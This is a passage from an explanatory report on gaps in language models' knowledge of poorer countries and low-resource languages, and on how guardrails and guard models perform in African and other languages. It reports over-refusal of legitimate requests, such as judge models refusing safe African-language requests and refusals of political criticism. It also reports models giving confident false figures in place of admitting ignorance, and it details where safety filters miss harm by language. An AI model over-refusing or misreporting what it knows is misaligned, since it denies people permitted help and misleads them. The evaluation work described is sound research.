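A model usually has to see a fact many times in training before it can recall it reliably. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured how recall depends on model size and how common the topic is. They asked 38 models, in English, for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference from 0 to 1, depending on whether it existed, had the right details and was relevant. To estimate how often a topic appeared in training text, they counted the publications about it in a public catalogue.

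Results from 16 of the models fitted this equation:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. By this equation, a topic with a tenth as many publications needs a model about twice as large to get the same score. The table gives the predicted scores for the most and least common topics.

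| Model size | Climate change (1.2 million publications) | Preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 publications) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The equation accounts for about 60% of the variation in scores. It may exaggerate the effect of rarity, because a topic with 32 publications also has far fewer right answers to find. Smith and colleagues didn't test facts about countries, but models probably have the same difficulty with a crop statistic that appears on only a few web pages.

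Very large models recall much more. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. But across all 24 topics, its scores were almost unrelated to the number of publications, because it did well on nearly all of them. The equation suggests that raising its score on rural dropout to 0.90 would take tens of trillions of parameters, so building larger models is an expensive way to cover the rarest facts.

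When a model can't recall a fact, it often produces something typical instead. A one-billion-parameter Llama gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same 1971 book listed under different years. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave a first author called Smith for all 24 topics.

Models often answer questions about a place with what is typical of a better-covered country. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which models asked in Chinese about the colour of a wedding dress frequently answered white, although the traditional colour in China is red. Similarly, a chatbot asked about groundnuts near Kaolack could recommend a fungicide and dose from an American guide to growing peanuts. Even if the advice is correct for Georgia, it could be useless in Senegal, where the product may not be on sale.

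### Whether models know less about poorer countries

Several studies have found lower accuracy for poorer regions. WorldBench (2024) tested models on World Bank statistics about each country. Error rates were notably higher for lower-income countries, especially in sub-Saharan Africa, according to a summary in *BRoverbs* (2025), a study of Portuguese proverbs. The 30-point gap that Afolabi and colleagues found between Nigeria and the two rich countries they tested fits this pattern. *ListQA* (2026), which tests whether models can recall lists of facts from Wikipedia, also found that all model families did worst on African and Asian content. However, 78% of its questions were about North America, so the results for other continents are less certain.

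Wealth explains only part of the pattern. *ListQA* found that models did as well on South American content as on European content. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites another test in which models recalled events in the United States better than those in France or Brazil. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found smaller prediction errors for richer countries and those with more internet users. But income accounted for only 11% to 27% of the variation in error, depending on the model, and internet access for 8% to 24%.

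Two studies found the opposite pattern. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) asked four models for national figures on subjects such as AI research, patents and laws, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the true value. The models were right 35.1% of the time for Africa and 24.4% for Europe.

This probably has more to do with the questions than with what the models know about Africa. Hung used 18 indicators, and many were available for only some countries. Figures for the computing power used to train AI models, for example, covered just 22 countries, and the models almost never got these right. When the question is how many AI laws a country passed in 2023, a model can easily get it right by guessing zero if the country passed none. Hung's analysis adjusted for the broad theme of each question but not for the individual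 indicator, so an easier mix of questions could have raised Africa's score.

*Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) tested knowledge of time and place, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 did best on questions that included African countries. These questions may have been easier because most African countries have a single time zone and don't change their clocks. The two studies show that models don't do worse on every kind of fact about Africa, but they are weaker evidence about detailed local facts, such as the Nigerian survey figures.

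Hung's study also shows how hard it is for users to notice when a model lacks information about a place, because the model can easily give a confident figure anyway. The questions asked for a figure only if the model had the information. The models answered that they didn't know in less than 0.1% of cases, while 71.8% of their answers were wrong figures.

### Skewed judgements

The largest study of how a chatbot judges places is *The silicon gaze* (2026), by Kerche, Zook and Graham, at the universities of Oxford and Kentucky. Between March and May 2025, they sent 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, through its developer interface. Each question compared two places, such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" They told the model that it had to pick one and reply with only the name.

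The study used 311 comparisons, on topics including safety, business, bread and beauty, and covered 197 countries as well as some states, cities and neighbourhoods. Because a model may favour whichever place comes first, the researchers asked about every pair in both orders. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost a point if the model chose the other country both times, and otherwise got zero. A single comparison of all 197 countries took 38,612 questions.

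All high-income countries were in the top group for "smarter" people, while most African countries were in the lowest group and Chad came last. France ranked first for bread and for being "artsy", and sub-Saharan Africa ranked low for bread despite its own baking traditions. But some places with relatively little text did well. Nigeria ranked high for music, which the researchers attribute to a few world-famous musicians, and Iran came first for poetry. A small amount of text can therefore give a country a good reputation as well as a bad one, if most of it is about the same thing.

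Kerche, Zook and Graham describe five overlapping causes:

- **Availability:** The model has little text about a place, or little in a language it handles well.
- **Pattern:** The model repeats words that often occur together, such as a country's name and "smart".
- **Averaging:** Many different accounts of a place become one familiar story.
- **Trope:** The model repeats clichés, such as Costa Rica's reputation for relaxed living.
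- **Proxy:** Something easy to count stands in for something vague, such as venture capital for "entrepreneurial spirit".

These categories are plausible, but they are the researchers' interpretation of the rankings. The researchers had no access to the training data and did not test statistically whether, for example, venture capital predicts the ranking for entrepreneurial spirit. The University of Oxford (2026) announced that the study shows ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities. The study cannot establish amplification because it did not compare the model's judgements with its training text or with people's opinions.

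The method also makes weak preferences look strong, because a model that slightly but consistently favours a country gives it the same score as a model that overwhelmingly prefers it. ChatGPT's answers are less blunt in ordinary conversation. When the researchers asked it for the best country in the world, it listed several criteria and named different countries for each, though all were rich and most were Western.

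Some evidence suggests that such associations affect practical advice. In an experiment that Kerche, Hafner and colleagues cite, two models suggested jobs and salaries for someone who had been laid off in the United States. When the person was Mexican, the models suggested lower-paying jobs, and the median salary was the lowest of the 20 nationalities tested. Both models are several generations old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

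#### How guardrails can hide a skew

About 16% of the country comparisons in *The silicon gaze* ended in a tie or a refusal. Ties and refusals were most common for insulting questions, such as where people are uglier or lazier, and least common for questions about whole societies, such as safety or corruption. Kerche, Zook and Graham suspect that post-training taught the model to avoid insulting individuals. But the 16% is not a refusal rate, because a tie can also result from the model always choosing the first country named.

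OpenAI responded that the latest versions of ChatGPT include additional safeguards, according to Eastern Eye's *ChatGPT labels UK's poorer areas as 'most racist' and 'stupid'*. A safeguard could block answers that call people in certain places stupid without changing the associations the model has learned. Those associations might still affect a travel recommendation or a business plan that contains nothing for a filter to block.

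Even a model that reproduced its training text perfectly could be one-sided, because outsiders write much of the English text about poorer countries. Foreign journalists tend to cover wars and disasters, aid agencies describe needs, and travel writers describe beaches. North Korea ranked as having the worst "vibes" and the stingiest people, and most English text about it is probably foreign news. More text of the same kind might improve a model's facts about a country without making its judgements more balanced.

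### Facts that stay in one language

Models share much of what they learn between languages, but not reliably. A model that learned a fact in one language may fail to recall it when asked in another. Well-known facts appear in many languages, so the model has several ways to learn and recall them. A fact about a district in Senegal may appear only in French or only in Wolof, and answering a question about it in English depends on the connections the model has learned between the two languages.

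In the Nigerian statistics test by Afolabi and colleagues, the models lost nearly half of their accuracy when the language switched from English to Yorùbá. Letting them answer in English hardly helped, so they probably had trouble understanding the question or finding the fact, but the test couldn't separate these two problems.

Giving a model the relevant documents reduces its reliance on memory, but the language of the documents still affects its accuracy. Liu and colleagues, in an experiment cited by Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, gave models recent news in English, German, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. The models answered 57.6% of questions correctly with the documents in their original languages and 61.6% with the documents translated into English. These are all large languages, and the gap would probably be wider for documents in Hausa or Wolof, which models understand less well.

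### What web search adds

Many chatbots can search the web, which should help with recent events and rare facts. But search engines favour some sources over others, and the chatbot then selects from the results.

Kerche, Hafner and colleagues compared three search engines with four AI models that had web access. They asked about 1,901 news events from April and May 2025 in nine Latin American countries, varying the language of the question and the user's location. For people searching from their own country in its main language, an average of 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned were domestic. The domestic share was lower for all four AI models, by between 3.6 percentage points (GPT-4o mini) and 11.6 points (Perplexity).

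These local searches were in Spanish or Portuguese everywhere except Haiti, where they were in French, so a shortage of text in those languages can't easily explain the result. Countries with more registered websites generally had a higher share of domestic news, and only Brazil and Argentina averaged above 50% on every system. These models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may choose sources differently.

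Asking in English can make the sources less local. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) examined the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. When the researchers asked the same health questions in a country's main native language instead of English, the share of local sources rose substantially, to 57.5% in Japan and 36.4% in South Korea. Switching from English to a language like Wolof, which has few health or farming websites, might not help as much. French would be a better choice for finding Senegalese sources, because Senegal's institutions publish in it.

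#### Who gets cited on African crises

*When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible* (Hezron Ochiel, African Arguments, August 2026) examined which organisations ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity cite about humanitarian crises in ten African countries, including Sudan, Nigeria and Kenya. Of 1,083 citations, 5.5% were to organisations based in the country concerned and 68.8% to UN agencies or other multilateral bodies. The five most-cited organisations, led by UNICEF, accounted for 40.3% of all citations.

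Local citations varied widely by country. Kenyan organisations received 31 of the 60, while none of the 100 citations about the Democratic Republic of the Congo was to an organisation based there. All the questions were in English, which probably put Congolese organisations at a disadvantage, since many publish in French. Ochiel couldn't recover every source from some of the chatbots, but the ChatGPT data were complete and gave similar results: 7.2% of citations were to local organisations and 70.9% to multilateral ones.

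*When AI Cites Local Sources on African Crises, Who Else Gets Cited?* (2026), a follow-up on the news site iAfrica, reports that 28 of the 33 answers citing a local organisation also cited a UN body.

A fair share is hard to define. UN agencies publish a great deal about these crises, often in English, and are the obvious source for some questions. For example, the UN refugee agency compiles refugee figures that no single local group could collect. UN reports also draw on information from local organisations and governments, so a citation to the UN may indirectly lead to local knowledge. Ochiel doesn't propose a quota, and the study could not establish how many suitable local sources existed for each question.

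A reasonable standard would be the share of reliable, relevant documents on each subject that local organisations publish. Somebody would have to count the documents separately for each country, in all the languages used there. This share would probably be higher for a question about which clinics in a town are open than for one about national refugee numbers.

Until somebody does that, an ordinary search engine is a useful comparison, as it was in Latin America. If a chatbot cites fewer local organisations than the search engine returns for the same question, the chatbot is adding to the skew. If both return few, the cause is more likely to be what organisations publish or how search engines rank it. Some of the skew could also be deliberate, because a developer may favour sources it considers trustworthy. Companies disclose little about how they choose sources, so users can't tell whether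 the skew comes from a rule favouring well-known institutions or from a shortage of local pages.

### The extra work for users

Unreliable answers make more work for users. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) use the title phrase to mean the work people do to make AI usable when it doesn't suit their circumstances. They surveyed 411 AI users, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria, and sorted the users' complaints into four groups. The percentages are for the 385 people whose answers fitted at least one group.

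| Type of problem | Examples | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | Misunderstands accent or language, lacks cultural awareness | 51.9% |
| Infrastructural | Needs a stronger internet connection, loads slowly | 43.1% |
| Epistemic | Gives wrong answers, doesn't show sources | 33.8% |
| Interaction | Hard to write prompts that work | 14.0% |

The study reports that all 385 participants had at least one problem, but that is because it left out people whose answers didn't fit any group. The participants were also unusually young (about 95% were under 35) and well educated (about 85% had some higher education), so people with older phones or less English may well have more trouble. The survey had no comparison group in, say, Britain, so it can't show how much of this work is specific to Kenya and Nigeria.

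Most participants (84.6%) said they checked AI answers against another source. Checking was more common among people who complained about wrong or unsupported answers (91.5%) than among the others (80.8%). The survey didn't measure how long checking took or what it cost. Only 9.2% of users complained of wrong answers, but complaints are a poor guide to how many wrong answers users received, since a false figure stated confidently is easy to miss.

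Google was the most common way to check, used by 64.5%. It can expose a false date or statistic, but it is less likely to correct a one-sided account if the search results come from the same international organisations. In the Latin American study, Google returned a smaller share of domestic news than the other two search engines. Checking also uses mobile data, and people with connection problems checked slightly less often (80.7% against 87.2%), though this could be chance.

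## How guardrails work, and how they behave in languages they were not built for

Missing knowledge explains many poor answers, but developers also restrict chatbots on purpose, using guardrails. Some guardrails are part of the model and others are part of the software around it, and the two kinds tend to leave different traces.

| Guardrail | How it works | What the user usually sees |
|---|---|---|
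| Refusal training | Post-training teaches the model to decline some requests | A refusal in the model's own words, often with a reason or a safer suggestion |
| Guard model on questions | A separate model checks each question before the chatbot answers | A stock sentence or an error message, with no answer at all |
| Guard model on answers | A separate model checks the answer during or after writing | An answer that stops partway, disappears or gives way to a stock sentence |
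| Standing instruction | The company adds text before every conversation, such as an order to discuss only banking | A polite redirection to what the product is for |
| Topic or country rule | Software blocks certain words or subjects, sometimes only in one country | The same fixed reply whenever the subject comes up, or a missing feature |

These traces can be misleading. A length limit or a lost connection can also cut an answer short. A stock English sentence in the middle of a Wolof conversation probably comes from software outside the model, but a model that writes Wolof badly may also switch to English to refuse. People who use a model through its API often learn more than chat users, because they may get an error code that names a filter.

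### How models learn to refuse

Refusal training works like other post-training, except that the examples include harmful requests paired with good refusals. People can't compare millions of answers, so developers train a *reward model* to predict which answers people would prefer and score them accordingly. The chatbot then answers many practice questions, and training adjusts it towards higher-scoring answers.

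For each pair of answers, the reward model's training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

R is the score of an answer, and σ again gives a value between 0 and 1. If a refusal that people preferred scores two points higher than a harmful answer, the loss is about 0.13. The loss rises to about 0.69 if the two score the same, and to about 2.13 if the harmful answer scores two points higher. A reward model that picks the preferred answer only half the time does no better than chance, so it can't steer the chatbot towards refusing.

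In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue that this is true of low-resource languages. They put the accuracy of reward models in those languages at 49% to 50%, and conclude that post-training can't make up for missing pretraining text.

The evidence for that figure is thin. It comes mainly from one experiment in Shen and colleagues' *The Language Barrier* (2024), which used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and machine-translated preference judgements. The reward model picked the right answer 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, which included Hausa and Igbo. It was therefore weak in both groups, and bad translations may have made some of the Igbo pairs impossible to judge. Lucas and colleagues also cite a 23-language test called M-RewardBench, but *Lost in Translation*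 (2026) points out that none of its languages is low-resource.

Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the figure needs independent replication, but elsewhere they write that it holds regardless of model size, which an experiment on one small model can't show. Their opening example also attributes a failure in Javanese to GPT-5, but the 2024 paper they cite tested GPT-4.

The link to pretraining is plausible but poorly tested. *The Language Barrier* compared Llama 2 with a version that had extra multilingual pretraining, after both had received the same safety training. The extra pretraining reduced harmful answers by 2.4 percentage points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so it didn't narrow the gap between them.

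#### Good rankings, uneven scores

Newer reward models rank answers much better, at least in larger languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four reward models, and four general models prompted to act as judges, on professionally translated answers in 23 languages. Most of these models picked the better answer more than 90% of the time.

But the reward models scored the same answers differently depending on the language, with the lowest average scores in English and some of the highest in Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew. This matters when a developer accepts every answer above a fixed score. With one cut-off for all languages, the share of accepted answers differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. One reward model ranked safety answers correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but 23% of the English answers and 67% of the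 Ukrainian ones scored above the cut-off.

A filter like this would let more harmful text through in languages with less training data. Zhou and colleagues found that the evaluators tended to give higher scores to text they predicted less accurately, but this didn't fully explain the differences between languages. A separate cut-off for each language would help only if the software could reliably identify the language, which is difficult when people mix languages. The study included no sub-Saharan language, so we don't know whether the pattern holds in Hausa or Wolof.

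### Translated examples and few native raters

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and attributes weak safety training in these languages to several linked problems. Pretraining data includes too little text in these languages, few native speakers have supplied preference judgements, and most tests are translations that miss local kinds of harm. The review identifies only three safety or truthfulness tests made for African languages. It covers only studies published in English, so it may have missed local work.

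Preference judgements are expensive to collect. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) paid people an average of $25 an hour to compare answers in seven languages, including Yorùbá. Each comparison took about 12 minutes, so it cost about $5. At that rate, judging 233,804 pairs, the number Orange used for its Wolof models, would cost about $1.2 million for a single language. Simple preferences would cost less, because these raters had to write reasons for five separate judgements, but the expense helps explain why developers translate English preferences instead.

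A small group of raters can also judge answers in a language by unusual standards. In *PRIMEAPE*, 15 people covered all seven languages. They rated two answers as equally truthful in 98.8% of the Spanish comparisons but only 28% of the Yorùbá ones. The Yorùbá answers may have contained more mistakes, or the raters may have understood the question differently. AI judges are not an easy substitute, because they agreed with people least in Yorùbá, and some small models rarely gave a valid verdict in that language.

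A chatbot used to translate training data for a guard model may refuse to translate a harmful example, and the refusal can end up in the data in place of the translation. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard model trained on 46 languages, lists this among the errors that are easy to miss. A guard model trained on a Hausa refusal labelled "harmful" could learn to block polite refusals in Hausa. About 62% of HaloGuard's training and evaluation examples are translations, so its developers added a check for refusals in other languages.

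Translation can also weaken an insult or lose its local meaning. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a Singaporean project in which training data that had only been translated made a filter worse. They also cite a study in which translating text into English before checking it worked better than multilingual filters for most low-resource languages. The two findings are compatible, since models are better at reading these languages than at writing them. But an English filter will still miss a danger its makers never considered, such as a toxic product sold in northern Nigeria.

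Training a finished model on text in a new language can also weaken its refusals, even when the text is harmless, according to another study in the review. Projects that adapt open models to African languages therefore need to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

### What "supported" means for a guard model

The number of languages that developers say their guard models cover varies widely. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) lists eight for Llama Guard 3, 17 for PolyGuard, 29 for DuoGuard and 100 for the model it introduces, also called CREST. Alibaba says its Qwen3Guard covers 119. In 2025, Microsoft's documentation listed eight languages in which the company had trained and tested its content filters, none of them from Africa, and advised customers to run their own tests in others.

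A long list of languages doesn't mean anyone has tested the filter properly in each one. Bansal and Mishra sorted 100 languages into eight groups by how similarly an existing multilingual model represents them, then trained CREST on only 13, one or two from each group. Swahili was the only sub-Saharan language among the 13. Their main tests covered another 11 languages, including Hausa and Afrikaans, and all the non-English test questions were machine translations.

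A guard model may work poorly even in a language it was trained on. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested three guard models and two simpler filters on hate speech in 11 languages. The harmless examples were deliberately difficult, such as statements quoting an insult to condemn it. The hateful ones contained no slurs or swear words. The table gives results for the two larger guard models.

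| Language | Harmless text flagged, Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless text flagged, PolyGuard | Hate missed, Qwen3Guard 8B | Hate missed, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 60.7% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 69.0% | 63.4% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 56.7% | 77.1% | 40.0% |

PolyGuard was trained on Arabic and Hindi, among other languages, but in Arabic it flagged more harmless text than in any other language tested and missed far more hate than in English. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was much better than the 0.6-billion version at separating hate from harmless text in nine languages, but hardly better in Arabic or in Hindi written in Latin letters.

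The test was somewhat unfair, because developers built these guard models to check requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. Sabadin and colleagues also have a commercial interest, since two of the three work for an online-safety company. They tested no sub-Saharan language. Their results still show why a low rate of false alarms can be misleading. A simple keyword filter flagged only 4.3% of the harmless Arabic text, but it also missed every hateful statement.

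Guardrails can also work less well in some dialects of English. Lucas and colleagues tested 20 safety classifiers on 50 English dialects. Average accuracy was 82.8% in standard American English and 67.1% across the dialects, with the lowest score in White Zimbabwean English. Training on the dialects almost removed the overall gap, although the classifiers still missed more harm in six of them. Lucas and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence that later training can't repair shortages in pretraining. But training closed much more of the gap than it left, which suggests that suitable examples can fix most of the problem when the model already knows the language fairly well.

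#### The language of the rules

Some guard models follow a written policy that the customer supplies, and the language of that policy can change the verdict. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, by Pakzad and Nissani, published by Mozilla.ai, tested three guardrails on answers to questions that asylum seekers might ask. Each guardrail checked the same answers under English and Farsi versions of one policy.

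A guardrail called Glider gave substantially different scores in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on which chatbot had written the answers. One based on GPT-5-nano gave a different verdict in 10% to 21% of cases. The third, FlowJudge, gave different scores in at most 3.3% of cases, but that may be because it scored nearly everything high. Pakzad and Nissani ran Glider and FlowJudge only once, so some of Glider's differences could be random.

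The explanations were also sometimes wrong. Glider criticised an answer for naming people it hadn't mentioned, and under the Farsi policy one guardrail assumed without evidence that a user was Syrian. In Farsi conversations, the GPT-5-nano guardrail sometimes confused the user's question with the chatbot's answer. An asylum seeker who mentions buying a new phone could then have a harmless reply blocked.

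General policies can also miss dangers that depend on the user's situation. Advice to contact one's embassy is harmless for most travellers, but it could expose a political refugee to the government they fled. A company would have to write this risk into the policy, in a language the guardrail handles well.

### AFRIGUARD: ten African languages

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yorùbá and Zulu. Azime and Alabi also led the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*. *AFRIGUARD* has about 2,000 questions per language, half of them reserved for testing, while earlier safety tests for African languages typically had a few hundred.

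The researchers used companies' policies and African policy papers to define ten categories of harm, such as fraud, hate and high-risk advice. They had the chatbot Grok 3 write roughly 500 scenarios for each language, set in a country where people speak it. They chose Grok partly because other models sometimes refused to write about sensitive subjects. For each scenario, Grok wrote two safe requests and two unsafe ones. In a Swahili scenario about fake charities collecting money for refugees in eastern Congo, a safe request asks how to register a charity legally, and an unsafe one asks for help with the fraud.

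Pairing requests this way makes the test harder to pass by spotting keywords, because both kinds mention the same place and problem. Three native speakers labelled each request as safe or unsafe. Google Translate then produced the African-language versions, and native speakers corrected them.

The test has limits. The requests were originally in English, so they may not resemble what people type in Wolof. Grok was instructed to produce harmless requests and highly dangerous ones, which leaves out most borderline cases, such as questions about pesticide doses. All three annotators gave the same label to 98.8% of requests, and in four languages they never disagreed. Annotators also judged only 85% of the Wolof scenarios plausible, compared with at least 98.9% in every other language.

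#### Missed harm and false alarms

The first task was to label each request as safe or unsafe. Azime and colleagues report that nearly half of the guard models had F1 scores of 53.1% or less in African languages. Random guessing would score about 50%, because about half of the requests are safe.

Guard models with similar scores could make opposite errors. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful requests, while the others, such as ShieldGemma and PolyGuard, more often flagged harmless ones. Replacing one with another could therefore change the kind of error a Hausa speaker encounters without improving the service overall.

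General-purpose models usually did better than these specialised ones. The leading commercial models made few errors of either kind. The best open model was a 9-billion-parameter AfriqueQwen, which had extra pretraining in African languages and scored 90.6%. For this task, a model's ability in the language seems to have mattered more than whether it was built as a safety filter.

Naming the type of harm was much harder. The best models averaged only 54% across the ten categories in African languages, and the guard models averaged 33% or less. Many companies apply different rules to different subjects, so a guard model that mistakes a privacy problem for fraud may trigger the wrong rule.

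#### Unusable answers that look safe

Azime and colleagues also used an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to score ten models' answers to the requests, up to 2,500 per model, for safety, cultural understanding and language quality. The table gives each average out of 100, rounded to the nearest point, first for African languages and then for English translations of the same requests.

| Model | Safety | Cultural understanding | Language quality |
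|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97 / 99 | 93 / 97 | 86 / 99 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 / 88 | 77 / 80 | 69 / 93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69 / 88 | 72 / 83 | 47 / 74 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55 / 77 | 67 / 74 | 46 / 74 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 51 / 70 | 59 / 66 | 40 / 68 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 49 / 80 | 45 / 69 | 35 / 75 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47 / 67 | 44 / 76 | 6 / 54 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46 / 82 | 49 / 80 | 24 / 67 |
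| Qwen3.5 4B | 36 / 78 | 27 / 60 | 16 / 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 / 76 | 33 / 78 | 8 / 74 |

GPT-5.6 Luna was almost as safe in African languages as in English, so weak protection isn't inevitable, but Llama 3.1 8B lost 44 points for safety and 66 for language quality. A model can also recognise an unsafe request and still answer it unsafely. The 9-billion-parameter AfriqueQwen was very good at recognising such requests but scored only 55 for the safety of its own answers.

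Many of the weaker models' non-answers were unusable text. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance", which includes answers that are in the wrong language or misunderstand the question. Such replies help neither a fraudster nor an honest user. If a test counted them as refusals, the model would look safer than it is. If a developer later improved the model's Hausa, it might also start giving clear answers to harmful requests it had never learned to refuse.

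The scores depend on the judge, which comes from the same company as the top model. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges favoured answers from their own model family in nine of 12 pairings. This bias might explain part of GPT-5.6 Luna's lead over Gemini, but not its 60-point lead over Llama. Human reviewers agreed with 87% to 96% of the judge's labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yorùbá, but they were checking labels the judge had already assigned, which may have made agreement more likely.

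#### When the judge refuses

Guardrails also interfered when Azime and colleagues were choosing a model to judge the answers. Some commercial models refused, or their filters blocked the task. Claude Fable 5 failed to return a judgement on 3.4% of the safe English requests and 10.8% of the safe African-language ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged all the safe requests, but failed on 5.2% of the unsafe English requests and 36.3% of the unsafe African-language ones. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never failed.

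Claude's sample was fairly small, with about 350 safe requests in each group, and judging an answer is an unusual task. The researchers tried each request up to three times, so brief technical faults are an unlikely explanation. In this test, at least, the commercial guardrails were stricter in African languages than in English, the opposite of what happened with Llama Guard. This may be because a filter blocks more when it can't interpret a text confidently. An unfamiliar script may also contribute, since *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that non-Latin script alone can raise a guard model's "unsafe" score.

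### What fine-tuning changed

Azime and colleagues fine-tuned several small models on 46,306 examples from AFRIGUARD and a larger companion set covering more countries. In one version, called plain training, each example paired a request with a suitable answer or refusal. In the other, the model also had to state whether the request was safe and which category of harm it involved. The table gives average scores in African languages.

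| Model and training | Safety | Cultural understanding | Language quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, before | 50.5 | 58.2 | 39.4 |
| After plain training | 73.9 | 47.8 | 55.0 |
| After training with labels | 38.5 | 32.9 | 19.1 |
| Tiny Aya Earth, before | 50.3 | 44.0 | 35.3 |
| After plain training | 68.7 | 43.8 | 47.3 |
| After training with labels | 66.4 | 42.6 | 46.0 |

Plain training made both models much safer and improved their writing. Many unusable answers became proper refusals or suggestions of safer alternatives. But neither model's cultural understanding improved, and AfriqueQwen's fell by 10 points. Requiring the models to write the labels helped Tiny Aya Earth about as much as plain training did, but it made AfriqueQwen worse on every measure, for reasons that remain unclear.

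These gains are hard to reconcile with the claim that post-training can't work in low-resource languages. But AfriqueQwen had already learned a good deal about African languages in pretraining, so the result doesn't show that safety examples alone would be enough. Grok also generated both the training and test requests. The model could have learned to recognise Grok's phrasing of dangerous requests, so the improvement might be smaller with real users.

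The same caution applies to two small tools that the researchers trained. One is a guard model with 270 million parameters, which performed about as well on AFRIGUARD as models up to 30 times larger. It could run on cheap hardware, which would suit local organisations with small computing budgets.

The other tool detects whether a chatbot has refused. It scored above 90% in both English and African languages, while an existing detector that wasn't trained on African languages scored below 70%. But the new detector is given the request as well as the reply, and in its training data every unsafe request came with a refusal and every safe one with an answer. It could have learned to label the request and ignore the reply. If so, it would count a garbled response to a dangerous request as a refusal, which is the mistake AFRIGUARD warns against. Ruling this out would require testing the detector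 on unsafe requests that received harmful or unusable answers.

### Two costs for the same users

Lucas and colleagues argue that chatbots protect speakers of low-resource languages less from harm and also refuse more of their legitimate requests. Each problem has good evidence separately. How often both occur in the same product is less certain, since some guard models make mostly one kind of error, but PolyGuard's results in Arabic show that they can occur together.

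Adjusting a filter's cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a guard model gave dangerous and harmless Wolof questions about pesticides nearly the same scores, a strict cut-off would deny farmers advice on safe handling, while a loose one would let through instructions for poisoning someone. The only way to reduce both is to make the model better at telling the questions apart, which requires Wolof examples of each kind.

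Lucas and colleagues note that over-refusal can also push people to switch languages or use less regulated products. If a farmer near Kaolack gives up on Wolof and asks in French, the developer has less evidence that anyone wants Wolof, and a neighbour who doesn't know French can't switch at all.

They propose that developers publish two figures for each language: how often a model produces forbidden content when someone tries to elicit it, and how often it refuses requests that the local community considers legitimate. Fluent speakers would check the results. For low-resource languages, AFRIGUARD suggests also publishing the share of unusable answers, because a model that writes nonsense could score well on the first two figures.

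Such figures are reliable only if the tests are large. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a filter had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and was tested on 100 cases per language, the measured rates for the best and worst languages would still differ by about 9 percentage points by chance. Detecting one language with an error rate 10 points higher than the others would take about 200 cases per language for each kind of error. AFRIGUARD has about 500 safe and 500 unsafe test requests per language, which is enough to detect such a difference but too few for separate comparisons in all ten categories of harm.

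## Political questions, where rules and censored text are hard to separate

Suppose a student in Dakar asks a chatbot, in good French, for a leaflet criticising the president, and the chatbot refuses. Weak French is an unlikely reason, and a leaflet doesn't endanger anyone's health as wrong advice on pesticides might. The refusal still has three possible causes.

The developer may have a rule about politicians or a particular country, either by choice or because a government demanded it. If there is no such rule, people who rated answers during post-training may have preferred cautious ones whenever a request sounded risky, and the model may have extended that caution to leaflets about presidents. Or the training text may contain little criticism of this president because newspapers were afraid to print it. Instead of refusing, a model trained on such text might write a leaflet too mild to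 be useful or repeat the government's account.

A company can withdraw a rule or retrain an overcautious model, but it can't collect articles that nobody was free to publish.

### Leaders that models decline to criticise

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026, provides good evidence that models treat leaders differently. The Board rules on disputed posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds it through a trust but had no role in the study, which included one of Meta's models.

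The researchers put seven requests to ten models from six companies. Two requests were for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical poem), three were for a yes-or-no opinion, and two involved violence. The targets were four leaders or institutions in each of ten places. In Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, the authorities actively enforce laws against criticising these targets. In Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, such laws don't exist or are hardly ever enforced. The researchers made each request five times and collected 13,524 replies.

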